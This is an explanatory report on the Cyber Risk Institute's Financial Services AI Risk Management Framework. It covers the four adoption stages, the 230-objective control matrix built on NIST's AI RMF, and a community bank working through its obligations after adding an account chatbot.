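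Federal usage is also inconsistent. Giella found that a State Department page described a program as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for SI in science, and six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. A California bank with both state and federal supervisors could receive letters that use different terms for the same chatbot's technology.

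In banking, the OCC has already switched to SI, which it uses throughout its November framework. The framework has its own technical lexicon, so national banks have a glossary from their supervisor as well as the industry's. Its definition of SI starts from the same statute but adds the promise, potential and advancing capabilities of the technologies. Examiners can check whether a program makes predictions, but they have no clear test for promise or potential, so they will probably rely on the statutory part of the definition.

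Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the difficulty for a bank's compliance staff is "how to manage two vocabularies". "AI" and "SI" may refer to the same systems in one setting and not in another. A bank can easily fix part of this by adding a line to its AI policy saying that "SI" in a federal document means AI as Congress defined it, unless the document gives another meaning. It can also search regulators' websites for both terms so that it doesn't miss new guidance. It should not simply replace "AI" with "SI" in its contracts, since a supplier could later argue that the parties meant something beyond ordinary AI.

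A change in the legal definition would be more serious. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of SI to Congress, including possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Wiley expects any new wording to affect other laws that use the current definition, including those behind NIST's work on AI standards. It also warns of a growing gap between federal terms and those in international standards, state laws and companies' own policies. Congress may not cooperate. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would keep "SI" for models that have reached or are close to real superintelligence.

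So far, the order has damaged the common vocabulary less than its name suggests. It changed a term but not the statutory scope, so a bank can still translate between the old term and the new one. The bank could no longer do this if Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable systems. A credit-scoring model could then count as AI in the Lexicon and in the bank's contracts but not under the federal definition, and the bank would again have to check which systems each document covers.

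## The questionnaire that places an institution in one of four stages

What a bank counts as AI also affects how much of the Framework applies to it. A bank starts with the AI Adoption Stage Questionnaire, which sorts institutions into four stages by how they use AI. A bank at the lowest stage, Initial, has 21 control objectives to consider, and a bank at the highest, Embedded, has all 230.

### Answering the questionnaire

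KPMG recommends that an institution first form a working group with people from technology, risk and compliance, the business lines and senior management. The group then compares the institution's current practices with a series of statements on six dimensions:

- business impact, or how much the institution's work and decisions depend on AI
- governance, or who oversees AI and under what rules
- deployment model, or how the AI runs and who can reach it
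- third-party AI use, or how far the institution relies on suppliers' AI
- organizational goals, or what the institution wants from AI
- data sensitivity and criticality, or what information the AI handles and how much harm its loss or misuse would do

Few institutions will match all six statements for a single stage. According to FTI Consulting, the group resolves mixed answers by starting with the statements for Embedded and working down through Evolving and Minimal to Initial, stopping at the first stage where any statement applies.

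The highest match therefore decides the result. A bank with five answers at Minimal (stage 2) and one at Embedded (stage 4) is classified as Embedded. Averaging the answers would give about 2.3 and probably place the bank at Minimal. Taking the highest match is better for managing risk, because one badly controlled system can cause a serious loss however harmless the others are.

The rule fits some dimensions better than others, though. Governance and organizational goals reflect a bank's preparations and plans more than the harm its AI could do today. Depending on the exact wording of the statements, a bank that set up a thorough AI committee before buying any AI might match a high stage on governance alone, and would then take on more objectives because it had been careful.

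FTI Consulting calls the stages levels of maturity, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* calls the questionnaire a "maturity-based self-assessment". The word "maturity" is a little misleading, because the stages mostly reflect how much AI an institution uses and for what, not how well it controls that AI. For example, a bank that used AI in every department without testing any of it would be placed in the Embedded stage.

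### The four stages

KPMG summarizes the stages by business impact, technology and scalability, meaning how easily an institution could extend its AI to more people and tasks. *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute’s Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, lists the number of control objectives for each stage. The numbers are cumulative, so each stage keeps the objectives of the stages below it and adds more.

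| Stage | Business impact | Technology | Scalability | Control objectives | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | AI plays no part in critical functions or business decisions | Legacy systems, with no modern AI or in-house models | Separate systems that could not support broad use | 21 | – |
| Minimal | Staff use AI only for non-critical tasks | No AI that faces outsiders or handles sensitive data | Isolated applications with little integration | 126 | 105 |
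| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes, but not critical business decisions | More AI and data processing, but no in-house models | Systems with potential for wider use that cannot yet scale | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | AI provides autonomous insights in critical business functions | Autonomous decisions with sensitive data or in-house models | Fully scalable systems across the whole institution | 230 | 37 |

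The move from Initial to Minimal adds 105 objectives, almost half of the total. Judging by the definitions, one reason may be that an institution at the Initial stage has little or no AI in operation, so it has no system to test, no AI supplier to hold to a service level and no AI incidents to report. Even one modest system needs an owner, rules for its use, tests, monitoring and a plan for failures, so most of these tasks become relevant together.

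A bank can reuse much of this for later systems. For example, it can extend an incident procedure from one AI tool to a second, which may be why the next two stages add fewer objectives. The 67 objectives added at Evolving presumably deal mostly with sensitive data and outside users, and the last 37 with autonomy and scale.

### A community bank adds a chatbot

Suppose a community bank with 60 employees gives 12 of them an AI assistant. They may use it only to draft internal documents, such as meeting agendas and training notices, and may not enter customer data. The bank has no other AI, and its loan officers decide every loan application themselves.

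The bank starts at the top of the questionnaire. Embedded doesn't fit, because the assistant makes no decisions and has no role in a critical function. Evolving doesn't fit well either, because an employee edits each draft and the assistant processes no sensitive data. The bank matches the descriptions for Minimal, because the task is non-critical, customers never see the assistant, and it isn't connected to the bank's other systems. This stage has 126 objectives.

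A supplier then offers the bank a chatbot for its website. Customers can sign in and ask for their balance or recent payments, and the chatbot looks up the answer in their account data. It can't move money or change a customer's details.

| Description of Minimal | With the drafting assistant | After adding the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Only non-critical tasks | Fits | Doubtful, since customers may act on a wrong balance |
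| Not external-facing | Fits | No longer fits |
| No sensitive data | Fits | No longer fits |
| Isolated, with little integration | Fits | Doubtful, since the chatbot connects to account records |

The bank now fits the Evolving stage, which *US Treasury publishes AI risk Guidebook for financial institutions* (Shaon, 2026) describes as including applications "that involve sensitive data or external services". The chatbot involves both. The bank still doesn't fit the Embedded stage, because the chatbot makes no decisions for the bank and the bank built no model of its own.

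One product has therefore added 67 objectives, an increase of more than half. If each took an employee 10 hours to assess and document, the bank would need 670 hours, or about four months of one person's time. The figure could be lower, because the bank may already meet some of the objectives through its existing supplier checks and incident handling. The bank should still make this estimate before it signs the contract. KPMG suggests comparing current practices with the objectives for both the current and desired stages, so the bank could answer the questionnaire as if the chatbot were already running.

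Real community banks may leave the Minimal stage sooner than this one. In *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026), Brendt Lauck of the accounting firm Eide Bailly says they are "just getting their feet wet" with tools that summarize emails and draft documents. But he says they also use AI to report changes in customer files, drawing on data from the core system that holds customers' records. Nobody outside the bank sees those reports, but the AI handles sensitive data, which KPMG's description of Minimal excludes. An AI that summarizes emails could also handle sensitive data if a customer has written in about a missed payment.

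### What small institutions gain

The stages let a bank with one AI drafting assistant postpone 104 of the Framework's 230 objectives. Without them, it would face the same objectives as a bank whose models approve loans on their own, and it might ignore the Framework or spend its limited staff time on controls for risks it doesn't have.

The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation*, its 2026 comments on the Financial Stability Board's sound practices for AI, also supports adjusting risk frameworks to an institution's size and uses so that small institutions are not "crushed by compliance costs". The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade association that helped draft the Framework, likewise wants small banks to be able to run pilots and low-risk projects without first building controls meant for the most sophisticated AI.

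Stages may also slow down a bank that would otherwise move too fast. Waldman (2026), in *Finding Your AI North Star*, argues that stages prevent the common mistake of giving everyone AI before oversight and monitoring are ready. He suggests starting with one or two limited uses, such as an assistant that answers employees' questions from approved internal documents. The advice is sensible, though Waldman has a commercial interest in orderly adoption as president of a company that sells risk management software and services to banks.

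However, few small banks may be able to stay at Initial, where only 21 objectives apply. According to ICBA's *Response to Consultation*, many community banks acquire AI when a supplier adds it to a product they already use, without choosing the model or being able to inspect it. A software update could therefore move a bank from 21 objectives to 126 before anyone there had decided to adopt AI. In practice, many small institutions will probably start with 126 objectives, or 55% of the total.

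An institution's stage also depends on how it uses AI, not on its size. An online lender with 25 employees and its own loan-approval model would be Embedded, with about nine objectives per employee and no relief for being small. That seems fair to its borrowers, who could suffer as much from a faulty model as the customers of a large bank.

### Gaps between the descriptions

The description of the Evolving stage seems to contradict itself. According to KPMG's summary, this stage "involves high-risk production applications", meaning systems in real use, but the institution does not use AI for critical business decisions. It is not obvious why the risk should be high if no critical decision depends on the AI.

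Both parts can be true if the risk comes from data or from contact with customers. The community bank's chatbot makes no decisions about loans or payments, but it would cause a serious privacy breach if it showed one customer another's account. On that reading, Evolving covers AI that can do serious harm without making the bank's important decisions.

The description works less well for a small bank that rents a credit model from a supplier and follows the model's recommendations on loans. Lending is a critical decision, so the bank seems to be past the Evolving stage. But it has built no model of its own, and its use of AI is not as widespread as it should be at the Embedded stage. Because one matching statement is enough, the bank would probably have to classify itself as Embedded and consider all 230 objectives. That may be right for the credit model, but it is a lot for a bank with one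 AI system.

Some uses of AI also fall between Minimal and Evolving. FTI Consulting considers a mid-sized bank that has a public chatbot directing people to help desk resources and gives all its employees ChatGPT. It thinks Evolving probably doesn't fit, since the bank doesn't intentionally process highly sensitive data through customer-facing AI. But in KPMG's summary, Minimal excludes anything external-facing, so the chatbot fits neither stage neatly. The fee chatbot from the earlier examples has the same problem if it only reads the public price list. FTI Consulting recommends the higher stage in such cases, because it makes the bank less likely to miss a control it needs. This advice is cautious, but it would also create more work for consultants.

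Older models could cause even larger differences. Suppose a bank's only automated system is a 20-year-old scoring formula, calculated from past repayments, that approves small loans without human review. Under Congress's definition this formula is AI, and because it makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data in a critical function, the bank is Embedded and has 230 objectives. If the bank counts the formula as a legacy system and not as AI, it is Initial and has 21. A bank in this position should write down its definition of AI before it answers the questionnaire.

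### Institutions rate themselves

A lower stage means less work, so institutions have a reason to underrate themselves. A bank that calls itself Minimal when it should be Evolving avoids 67 objectives, and one that calls itself Initial when it should be Minimal avoids 105.

Deliberate cheating is probably not the main problem, because the Framework is voluntary and a bank can avoid the work by not using it. The temptation to cheat would grow if boards, business partners or examiners started asking for a bank's stage. A low rating could also hurt a bank. FTI Consulting expects the classification to affect a bank's exposure to supervisors and lawsuits, and after an incident a bank might have to explain why it rated itself Minimal when it had a customer chatbot on its website.

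Honest mistakes seem more likely. A bank may have banned AI tools and believe it has none, while its employees paste work into a chatbot on their phones. The CRI calls this "shadow AI" and warned the Financial Stability Board that it reduces what an organization can see and oversee. A bank unaware of this use could place itself at the lowest stage and leave out controls it needs.

Sources disagree on whether the questionnaire helps institutions identify where they use AI. The advisory firm Grant Thornton says it does. FTI Consulting says institutions can't complete it properly without already knowing, and points out that building an inventory of AI systems is itself one of the Framework's tasks. FTI Consulting has the better argument, because although the questions may prompt managers to look for AI they had forgotten, a manager can't report a tool that nobody has mentioned. A bank should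 start with a rough inventory, including AI inside purchased products, and answer the questionnaire again when the inventory changes.

Even with a complete inventory, people in the same bank may disagree about its stage. The head of marketing may see ChatGPT as a drafting aid, while a loan officer knows that colleagues use it to summarize applications. Some of the stage descriptions are also vague. According to KPMG, systems at the Evolving stage "show potential for wider use", which could be true of almost any useful tool, including the community bank's drafting assistant. KPMG's summary of the Initial stage, "features limited and protective methods", is unclear too. Schneider Downs takes this to mean that the institution's protective methods are limited, while Waldman takes it to mean that its uses of AI are limited and protective.

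An outside reviewer could catch some of these errors, but many banks may not be ready for one. In Grant Thornton's 2026 survey, only 18% of banking leaders were fully confident they could pass an independent review of their AI controls within 90 days. The survey covered controls, not stage ratings, and Grant Thornton sells help with both. A cheaper check would be to have two groups in the bank answer the questionnaire separately and then discuss every difference.

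### One label for the whole institution

A bank that is cautious about AI can still have one dangerous use of it. Suppose the community bank had never bought the chatbot, but an analyst had started using an AI tool to rank loan applicants. If the analyst reports the tool, the whole bank moves to a higher stage, because the highest match sets the stage even when the bank's other uses are harmless. If nobody reports it, the bank stays at Minimal and the tool gets no attention.

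Even a correct label gives little information about where the risk is. A bank with one chatbot that reads account data and a bank with 30 such systems could both be labeled Evolving and have the same 193 objectives. The first bank also can't learn from the label that its chatbot needs much closer attention than its drafting assistant.

ICBA, like the OCC, wants risk assessments to focus on what each system does and is permitted to do. A bank could use one AI agent that summarizes documents and another that can start transactions, and both would fall under the same stage. The OCC's November framework, by contrast, sorts individual uses into tiers.

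Rating every use separately takes extra work, and it doesn't suit objectives that concern the whole institution, such as a policy on who may approve new AI. A bank can combine the two approaches by using its stage for shared policies and ranking its systems by the harm they could do. The community bank would still consider all 67 additional objectives after buying the chatbot, but it would apply most of them to the chatbot and leave the drafting assistant under its existing controls.

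## The matrix of 230 control objectives

Once a bank knows its stage, it uses the Risk and Control Matrix to find out what it should do. The matrix has one row for each control objective. The community bank with the account chatbot is at the Evolving stage, so it would work through 193 of the 230 rows.

### How the matrix is built

The control objectives form a fourth level beneath NIST's functions, categories and subcategories. KPMG explains that each has an ID, a name and a description. In the ID GV-1.1.1, "GV" stands for Govern, the first number for the category, the second for the subcategory and the third for the control objective. The CRI added only the last number, so a bank that already files its AI policies under NIST's subcategories can find the matching objectives without a conversion table.

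Each row also contains:

- a risk statement, which describes what could go wrong
- a trustworthy-AI principle, meaning whichever of NIST's seven characteristics the objective mainly supports
- the adoption stages at which the objective applies
- implementation guidance, with suggestions for putting the objective into practice

Users can filter the matrix by any of these categories. For example, a compliance officer could select every row on fairness, whichever function it belongs to. But each row shows only the primary principle, even where several apply. One privacy objective also covers data breaches, so a security team that looked only at rows marked "secure and resilient" might miss it.

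The risk statements are broad, and ZwillGen points out that a firm may adapt them to its own list of risks. A bank that tracks supplier failures can add AI suppliers to its existing entry instead of starting a second list. But two banks may then describe the same risk differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

### Reading one row

KPMG reproduces the first objective in the matrix together with the three levels above it:

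| Level | ID | Name | Description, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | GV | Govern | The organization has a culture of risk management |
| Category | GV-1 | Establishing Key Policies & Processes | Its policies and procedures for AI risk exist, are transparent and work |
| Subcategory | GV-1.1 | Legal & Regulatory Compliance | It understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI |
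| Control objective | GV-1.1.1 | AI Legal, Regulatory, & Policy Integration | It builds laws, contracts and sector requirements into its policies and operations, and checks that it still complies as they change |

Suppose a state passes a law requiring lenders to tell applicants, from 1 July, that AI helped to assess them. Under GV-1.1.1, a bank that has entered the law in a register and assigned it to a lawyer also has to amend its lending policy, add the notice to its letters, and check after 1 July that the letters contain it. The subcategory is less explicit, and a bank might think the first two steps are enough to satisfy it.

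KPMG does not reproduce the row's risk statement, principle, stages or guidance, so the following entries are hypothetical. The risk could be that the bank breaks a law because nobody realized the law applied to an AI system. "Accountable and transparent" seems the closest principle. The objective would make sense from an early stage, since even a bank that uses AI only to draft meeting agendas has a contract with the supplier. The guidance might be to name one person to track new rules and review the list every quarter.

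NIST's notes on Govern 1.1 help explain why the CRI didn't list the laws. Legal requirements can differ between applications and contexts, and NIST gives testing for disparate impact as an example. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. A bank may have to test for it in one state or for one product but not another, so a fixed list would be wrong for many of the matrix's users.

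### More than a third of the objectives are about governance

The CRI did not spread its objectives evenly over NIST's framework:

| Function | NIST subcategories | Share | Control objectives | Share | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 26% | 81 | 35% | 4.3 |
| Map | 18 | 25% | 47 | 20% | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 31% | 59 | 26% | 2.7 |
| Manage | 13 | 18% | 43 | 19% | 3.3 |
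| Total | 72 | 100% | 230 | 100% | 3.2 |

At the average of 3.2 objectives per subcategory, Govern would have about 61, but it has 20 more. Map and Measure each have about 11 fewer than they would at that average. KPMG says a subcategory generally has three to five objectives, but if every subcategory has at least one, then at least four in Map and four in Measure must have only one or two.

The emphasis on governance suits banks in some ways. Their supervisors have long expected boards and managers to answer for risks, and a test result is little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. The more than 100 participants probably also found governance tasks easier to agree on. A small credit union and a multinational bank can both name a responsible executive, but they would struggle to agree on how to test a language model.

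The counts are a poor guide to the workload, though. A bank does most governance tasks once for the whole institution but has to repeat many tests for each AI system. If it has 20 systems and 40 of the Measure objectives apply separately to each, it has 800 assessments to do under Measure, compared with 81 tasks under Govern.

The counts can also make a bank look safer than it is. A bank that met every objective under Govern, Map and Manage but none under Measure would have met 171 of 230, or 74%. It could hardly manage risks well without measuring them, but a board that saw only the total might be satisfied, so directors should ask for the figures by function.

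### Govern: rules for staff and suppliers

KPMG quotes only GV-1.1.1 in full. In Illinois Lawyer Now, the law firm Taft paraphrases ten numbered objectives that it chose because lawyers can help with them. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, covers more of the technical topics but omits the objective numbers. Both law firms' accounts are secondhand, so the CRI's exact wording may be stricter or looser.

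Under Govern 1.1.3, the organization sets up procedures, including audits and impact assessments, to check that its AI systems comply with the law. If a state bars lenders from considering medical debt, a bank without these checks might rewrite its lending manual but leave its scoring model deducting 30 points for an unpaid hospital bill. An auditor could find this by using the model to score two test applicants who differ only in that bill.

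Under Govern 1.2.3, the organization develops an acceptable use policy for AI. The obvious harm to prevent is an employee pasting a customer's tax return into a public chatbot to save time. A policy may prevent this if employees read it and have an approved tool for the same work. But as Taft words the objective, a bank meets it by writing the policy, even if employees never read it or have no such tool.

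Govern 1.2.3 is therefore closer to a control than to an objective. A bank should want customers' data to stay out of unapproved tools, and the policy is one way to achieve that, but a bank could meet the objective and still leak a customer's tax return. The overlap between controls and objectives seems to go beyond this row, since KPMG describes control objectives as "distinct policies, processes, or operational steps" and Taft calls them controls.

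Under Govern 6.1.1, the organization sets up a process for evaluating and selecting suppliers' AI products, with criteria for security, privacy, due diligence and contracts. Without such a process, the head of a business line could buy a chatbot after an impressive demonstration and discover only later that the contract lets the supplier train its own models on customers' conversations.

### Map: legal risks, affected people and data

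Under Map 4.1.1, the organization documents how it identifies and manages the legal risks of its AI systems, including those related to privacy, intellectual property and service providers. For example, a bank's marketing department might use an AI-generated picture that closely resembles a photographer's work, exposing the bank to a copyright claim it had not considered.

Under Map 4.1.3, the organization tells the relevant people about these risks and about changes in the law. This addresses a common problem in large organizations, where a lawyer may know that a rule has changed but not which models it affects, and the engineer who maintains those models may not know about the rule.

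Under Map 5.2.2, the organization consults stakeholders and draws up plans to detect, prevent and reduce harm. For example, a blind customer could tell a bank before launch that its new chatbot doesn't work with a screen reader, which the bank's own testers might never notice. Consumer groups seem to have been absent when the industry wrote the Framework, so this objective may be their best chance to influence how a bank uses AI. But its value depends on whom the bank counts as a stakeholder, and a bank that consulted only its own department heads might think it had done enough.

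The matrix also covers data quality, according to KPMG. Lowenstein Sandler mentions objectives on documenting training data, removing details that identify people, moving data across borders, and tracking "lineage" (where data came from and how it changed). Some of these probably belong under Map 2.3, where NIST covers how an organization collects and selects data.

Poor data can make a model wrong even if its code is perfect. Suppose a lender trains a credit model on loans from a year in which it let struggling borrowers skip payments. Only 2% of those loans defaulted, compared with 5% in a normal year. On $100 million of similar new loans, the lender would expect $2 million in defaults but might see $5 million. A reviewer who could see which year the data came from would have a good chance of catching the mistake.

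Lowenstein Sandler adds that regulators may order a company to destroy a model trained on improperly obtained data. A bank could then lose its fraud detection because of one bad dataset. The firm recommends designing models so that a bank can remove particular data without retraining everything. For example, a bank could split the training data into 20 parts and train a separate component on each, so that it would have to retrain only one component. This is sensible for a large bank that builds its own models, but a community bank that rents its AI can do little more than ask the supplier about it.

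### Measure: privacy, bias and whether the system works

Two of Taft's examples deal with privacy. Measure 2.10.1 combines an initial review of a system's privacy risks with procedures for handling incidents such as data breaches. For the account chatbot, the main danger is that one customer sees another's balance. Measure 2.10.3 covers tracking people's consent and handling their requests about their data. A customer might withdraw permission for the bank to use her payment history for marketing, while a copy stays in the data for next year's model.

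Bias in lending harms customers most directly. National Mortgage Professional reports that in 2025 the lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that its AI-driven lending had disproportionately harmed protected groups. NIST's subcategory on fairness, Measure 2.11, leaves the details of bias tests to lenders.

The Framework seems to fill in only some of these details. Lowenstein Sandler says it includes structured bias testing and adverse impact analysis, which compares how often different groups get a favorable decision. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.7, and under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. The lender could then check whether some input, such as years in the current job, causes much of the gap,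 and whether a model without it predicts defaults nearly as well.

A lender therefore has a type of measure, adverse impact analysis, and a list of protected groups from fair lending law. But Lowenstein Sandler mentions neither a ratio at which a model fails nor a schedule for repeating the test, so the lender may still have to set both itself.

This part of the matrix may add little for lenders that already do such tests. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), US institutions subject to fair lending laws have run algorithmic fairness programs for decades, although remarkably little is known about how these requirements work in practice. The matrix could make more difference outside lending. For example, a model that flags suspicious payments can freeze a customer's account, and a bank may never have compared how often this happens to different groups.

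Lowenstein Sandler lists "validation independence", meaning that the people who check whether a model does its job should not be the ones who built it. For example, developers who test a fraud model on the records it learned from might report that it catches 95% of fraud, while a validator who tests it on the following month's payments might find that it catches 70%.

The bank then has to keep checking the model, because even a well-tested one can get worse. As criminals change their methods, the same model might catch only half of all fraud by autumn. This is called "drift", and the firm's list also includes drift detection. Without it, the bank might not notice the problem until it has lost money.

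### Manage: suppliers, incidents and outages

Under Manage 3.1.5, the organization monitors the AI risks of third-party resources, including whether suppliers keep to their contracts. Suppose a contract requires 30 days' notice before the supplier replaces the model behind a bank's chatbot. If the supplier replaces it without notice, the bank's earlier test results no longer apply to the system its customers are using. The bank could detect the change by checking the model's version number every day or by rerunning some of its test questions.

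The number 3.1.5 suggests that this subcategory has at least five objectives, well above Manage's average of 3.3. Govern 6.1.1 and Map 4.1.1 also cover suppliers, so the same purchase can fall under three functions. This repetition has a purpose, because choosing a supplier, identifying the legal risks and monitoring the service are different tasks. However, a small bank would be wise to keep one file per supplier and refer to it under all three functions.

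For incidents, Lowenstein Sandler mentions events that require a supplier to act and clear routes for escalating problems. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* provides the structure: Manage 2.4 covers who can switch off a misbehaving system, and Manage 4.3 covers how an organization tracks errors, responds to them and recovers.

Suppose the account chatbot shows a customer someone else's balance on a Saturday night. The employee on duty sees the complaint within minutes, but only the head of digital banking can switch the chatbot off, and she is on a long flight. Better testing might have prevented the first error, but giving a second person the authority to switch off the chatbot would prevent most of the later ones.

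KPMG also lists operational resilience, the ability to keep working when something fails, among the matrix's topics. If a lender's AI sorts 300 applications a day and breaks down on Monday morning, 1,500 applicants will be waiting by Friday evening unless employees can still do the work by hand, a skill they can easily lose after a few years of automation.

### What is specific to finance?

Treasury presented the Framework as a version of NIST's text for the financial sector. Three of the subcategories show what the CRI added:

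| NIST subcategory | NIST's text, in brief | Control objective | What the CRI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1 | Policies address the AI risks of third parties, including infringement of their rights | 6.1.1 | A process for choosing suppliers, with criteria for security, privacy, due diligence and contracts |
| Measure 2.10 | The organization examines and documents privacy risk | 2.10.1 and 2.10.3 | Procedures for breaches, consent and customers' requests |
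| Manage 3.1 | The organization regularly monitors third-party risks and applies controls | 3.1.5 | Checks on whether suppliers keep to their contracts |

The CRI's versions are more practical. An employee who read Govern 6.1 might not know where to start, whereas 6.1.1 suggests a list of questions for suppliers. But neither these objectives nor the ten in Taft's summary mention loans, deposits or payments.

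None of the ten objectives, as Taft summarizes them, contains a number, a deadline or a pass mark. Each describes something the organization does, such as documenting, monitoring or consulting, and lets the organization decide how well it must be done. Taft picked objectives for lawyers, so the technical rows may be stricter, but the sample suggests that the matrix makes NIST's text more concrete about tasks than about results. That was probably unavoidable in a document for both community banks and multinationals, but it means that a careless bank could meet many of the objectives without doing the tasks well.

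The Framework's link to finance is easier to see in its sources. KPMG lists eight of the main ones, and four come from finance:

- SR 11-7, guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the OCC
- guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US supervisors coordinate their examinations
- the CRI Profile, the CRI's earlier adaptation of NIST's cybersecurity framework
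- guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator

SR 11-7 probably influenced the objectives on validation. Independent validation, ongoing monitoring and an inventory of models are established ideas in bank supervision, and SR 26-2, which has replaced SR 11-7, keeps all three, according to *Control 2.6*, a page from an independent compliance project. A bank with a good model risk program may therefore already do much of what Measure requires, while a company that sells AI to banks may be meeting these ideas for the first time.

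The other four sources apply beyond finance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. A table hosted by NIST matches Govern 1.1 with four parts of the standard, including those on writing and reviewing an AI policy. A bank that follows the standard could use one annual policy review for both the standard and GV-1.1.1.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the eight that is legislation, and it treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. European law may also have influenced Measure 2.10.3, since Taft's summary of the measure uses "data subject", the usual term in European privacy law for the person whose data an organization holds. US federal privacy law for banks relies more on notices and the right to opt out of some data sharing than on prior consent. A community bank with no foreign customers may therefore have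 less to do under this objective than a multinational bank.

KPMG lists one source as "NIST AI 600-1 (AI RMF 1.0)", which mixes up two documents. AI 600-1 is NIST's profile for generative AI, while AI RMF 1.0, the general framework, is AI 100-1. The CRI probably used both. The eighth source, a toolkit from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is for governments that use AI in public services, so its relevance to banks is less obvious.

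Because the matrix draws on so many sources, a bank that operates in New York, Frankfurt and Singapore can organize its controls in one table, which should save work. But meeting an objective doesn't mean that the bank complies with the law behind it. KPMG says the Framework supplements existing requirements and is not an exhaustive catalog of AI risks or controls, so the bank still has to read the AI Act itself.

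According to SmartSuite's *CRI AI RMF*, a guide from a software vendor, the CRI has also started to connect the matrix to its earlier CRI Profile by matching relevant control objectives with statements in the Profile. A bank's security team can use these matches to see where existing controls cover an AI system. For example, if the bank reviews every quarter who can log in to its payment system, it could include the AI tools that log in to that system instead of reviewing them separately.

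### What happens when NIST revises its framework

Because the CRI built the matrix on NIST's numbering, a NIST revision could affect every bank that uses the matrix. NIST is revising the AI RMF under the AI Action Plan, but version 1.0 was still current in May 2026, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), an unofficial guide.

The revision is most likely to affect Measure 2.12, which covers environmental impact, and the two subcategories of Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity. If each of these three subcategories has the average number of control objectives for its function, together they account for about 11 of the 230, or 5%.

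Removing all of Govern 3 would do more damage than its title suggests, because Govern 3.2 covers the roles of people who work with and oversee AI systems. For a bank, this includes who may overrule a model that rejects a loan. If NIST deleted the category, the CRI would have to find another place for the objectives on these roles.

Renumbering would affect more objectives than the deletion itself. If NIST removed Govern 3 and moved the later categories up, Govern 6 would become Govern 5, and the supplier objective GV-6.1.1 would become GV-5.1.1. About 30 objectives under Govern would get new numbers. Banks may have put the old numbers in policies, audit reports and supplier questionnaires, so a reader could look up a number and find the wrong objective.

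NIST can avoid this by leaving gaps in the numbering, as it did when it revised its cybersecurity framework in 2024. The CRI could also keep its old IDs or publish a conversion table. A bank can protect itself by recording each objective's name and the edition of the matrix along with the number.

If NIST only changes the wording of some subcategories, the effect should be small. The CRI would update the descriptions and check that the objectives below them still fit. Banks would need to do little unless an objective itself changed.

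The profile for critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage. NIST released a concept note on 7 April 2026 describing the profile's purpose, ahead of a full draft. The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the profile should be relevant to banks as well as to power companies and water utilities.

A profile doesn't replace the framework, so this one would not by itself change the matrix's numbering. It could go further on resilience than the matrix does, for example by recommending regular exercises in which a bank runs its payments without AI. The CRI would then have to decide whether to add objectives. Until it did, a bank could have two adaptations of the same NIST framework, one from its industry and one from NIST, with different guidance on preparing for an outage.

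NIST is also developing a profile that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, and published a preliminary draft in December 2025. Since the CRI Profile adapts that framework, the CRI may also have to update the links between its two sets of documents. Banks have no good reason to wait for these changes, because an inventory of AI systems, independent tests and someone who can switch off a faulty chatbot will be useful whatever reference numbers NIST assigns to these measures.

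## From an objective to proof: controls, evidence and a worked case

Once a bank has found the rows of the matrix that apply to it, it has to decide what to do about each one and what records to keep. The CRI wrote the Control Objective Reference Guide (the Reference Guide) to help with this. The guide runs to more than 400 pages, according to Lowenstein Sandler. There is also a Quick Start Guide for institutions that are just beginning.

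### What the Reference Guide contains

According to KPMG, the Reference Guide gives five illustrative controls for each control objective, "complemented by four examples of effective evidence". The more natural reading is four examples per objective rather than four per control, and the guide's length supports this. It has about 400 pages for 230 objectives, or less than two pages each, which is enough for five controls and four examples but very tight for five controls and 20 examples.

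| Stage | Objectives | Example controls | Evidence examples, at four per objective | Evidence examples, at four per control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21 | 105 | 84 | 420 |
| Minimal | 126 | 630 | 504 | 2,520 |
| Evolving | 193 | 965 | 772 | 3,860 |
| Embedded | 230 | 1,150 | 920 | 4,600 |

The 965 example controls are suggestions, so a bank at the Evolving stage doesn't have to introduce them all. One good control may be enough to meet an objective.

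KPMG warns that the examples are no "definitive guarantee" of satisfying regulators or auditors, because their suitability depends on the institution. It also advises weighing the value of evidence against the cost of producing it. For example, a bank could film every test of its chatbot, but a one-page report with the questions and answers would usually prove as much for far less work.

### The order of work

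KPMG recommends five steps:

1. Form the working group.
2. Complete the questionnaire to find the institution's stage.
3. Compare current practice with the objectives that apply.
4. Write a roadmap that says which gaps to close first and when.
5. Use the Guidebook and the Reference Guide to design controls and collect evidence.

This order is sensible, with two changes. FTI Consulting suggests that a bank make a rough inventory of its AI before the questionnaire. The bank should also open the Reference Guide at step 3, because its staff will struggle to judge their current practice without knowing what good practice looks like.

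The community bank has 60 employees, 12 of whom use a drafting assistant. It is about to launch its account chatbot, so it has 193 objectives to consider. Its working group consists of the chief operating officer, the compliance officer, the IT manager and the head of retail banking, who will be responsible for the chatbot. KPMG would also include AI developers, but the bank has none, so the group calls the supplier's engineer when it needs one.

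The group lists the assistant and the chatbot, then asks the bank's other suppliers whether their products use AI. The payroll company has added an AI assistant to its software, so the inventory has three entries.

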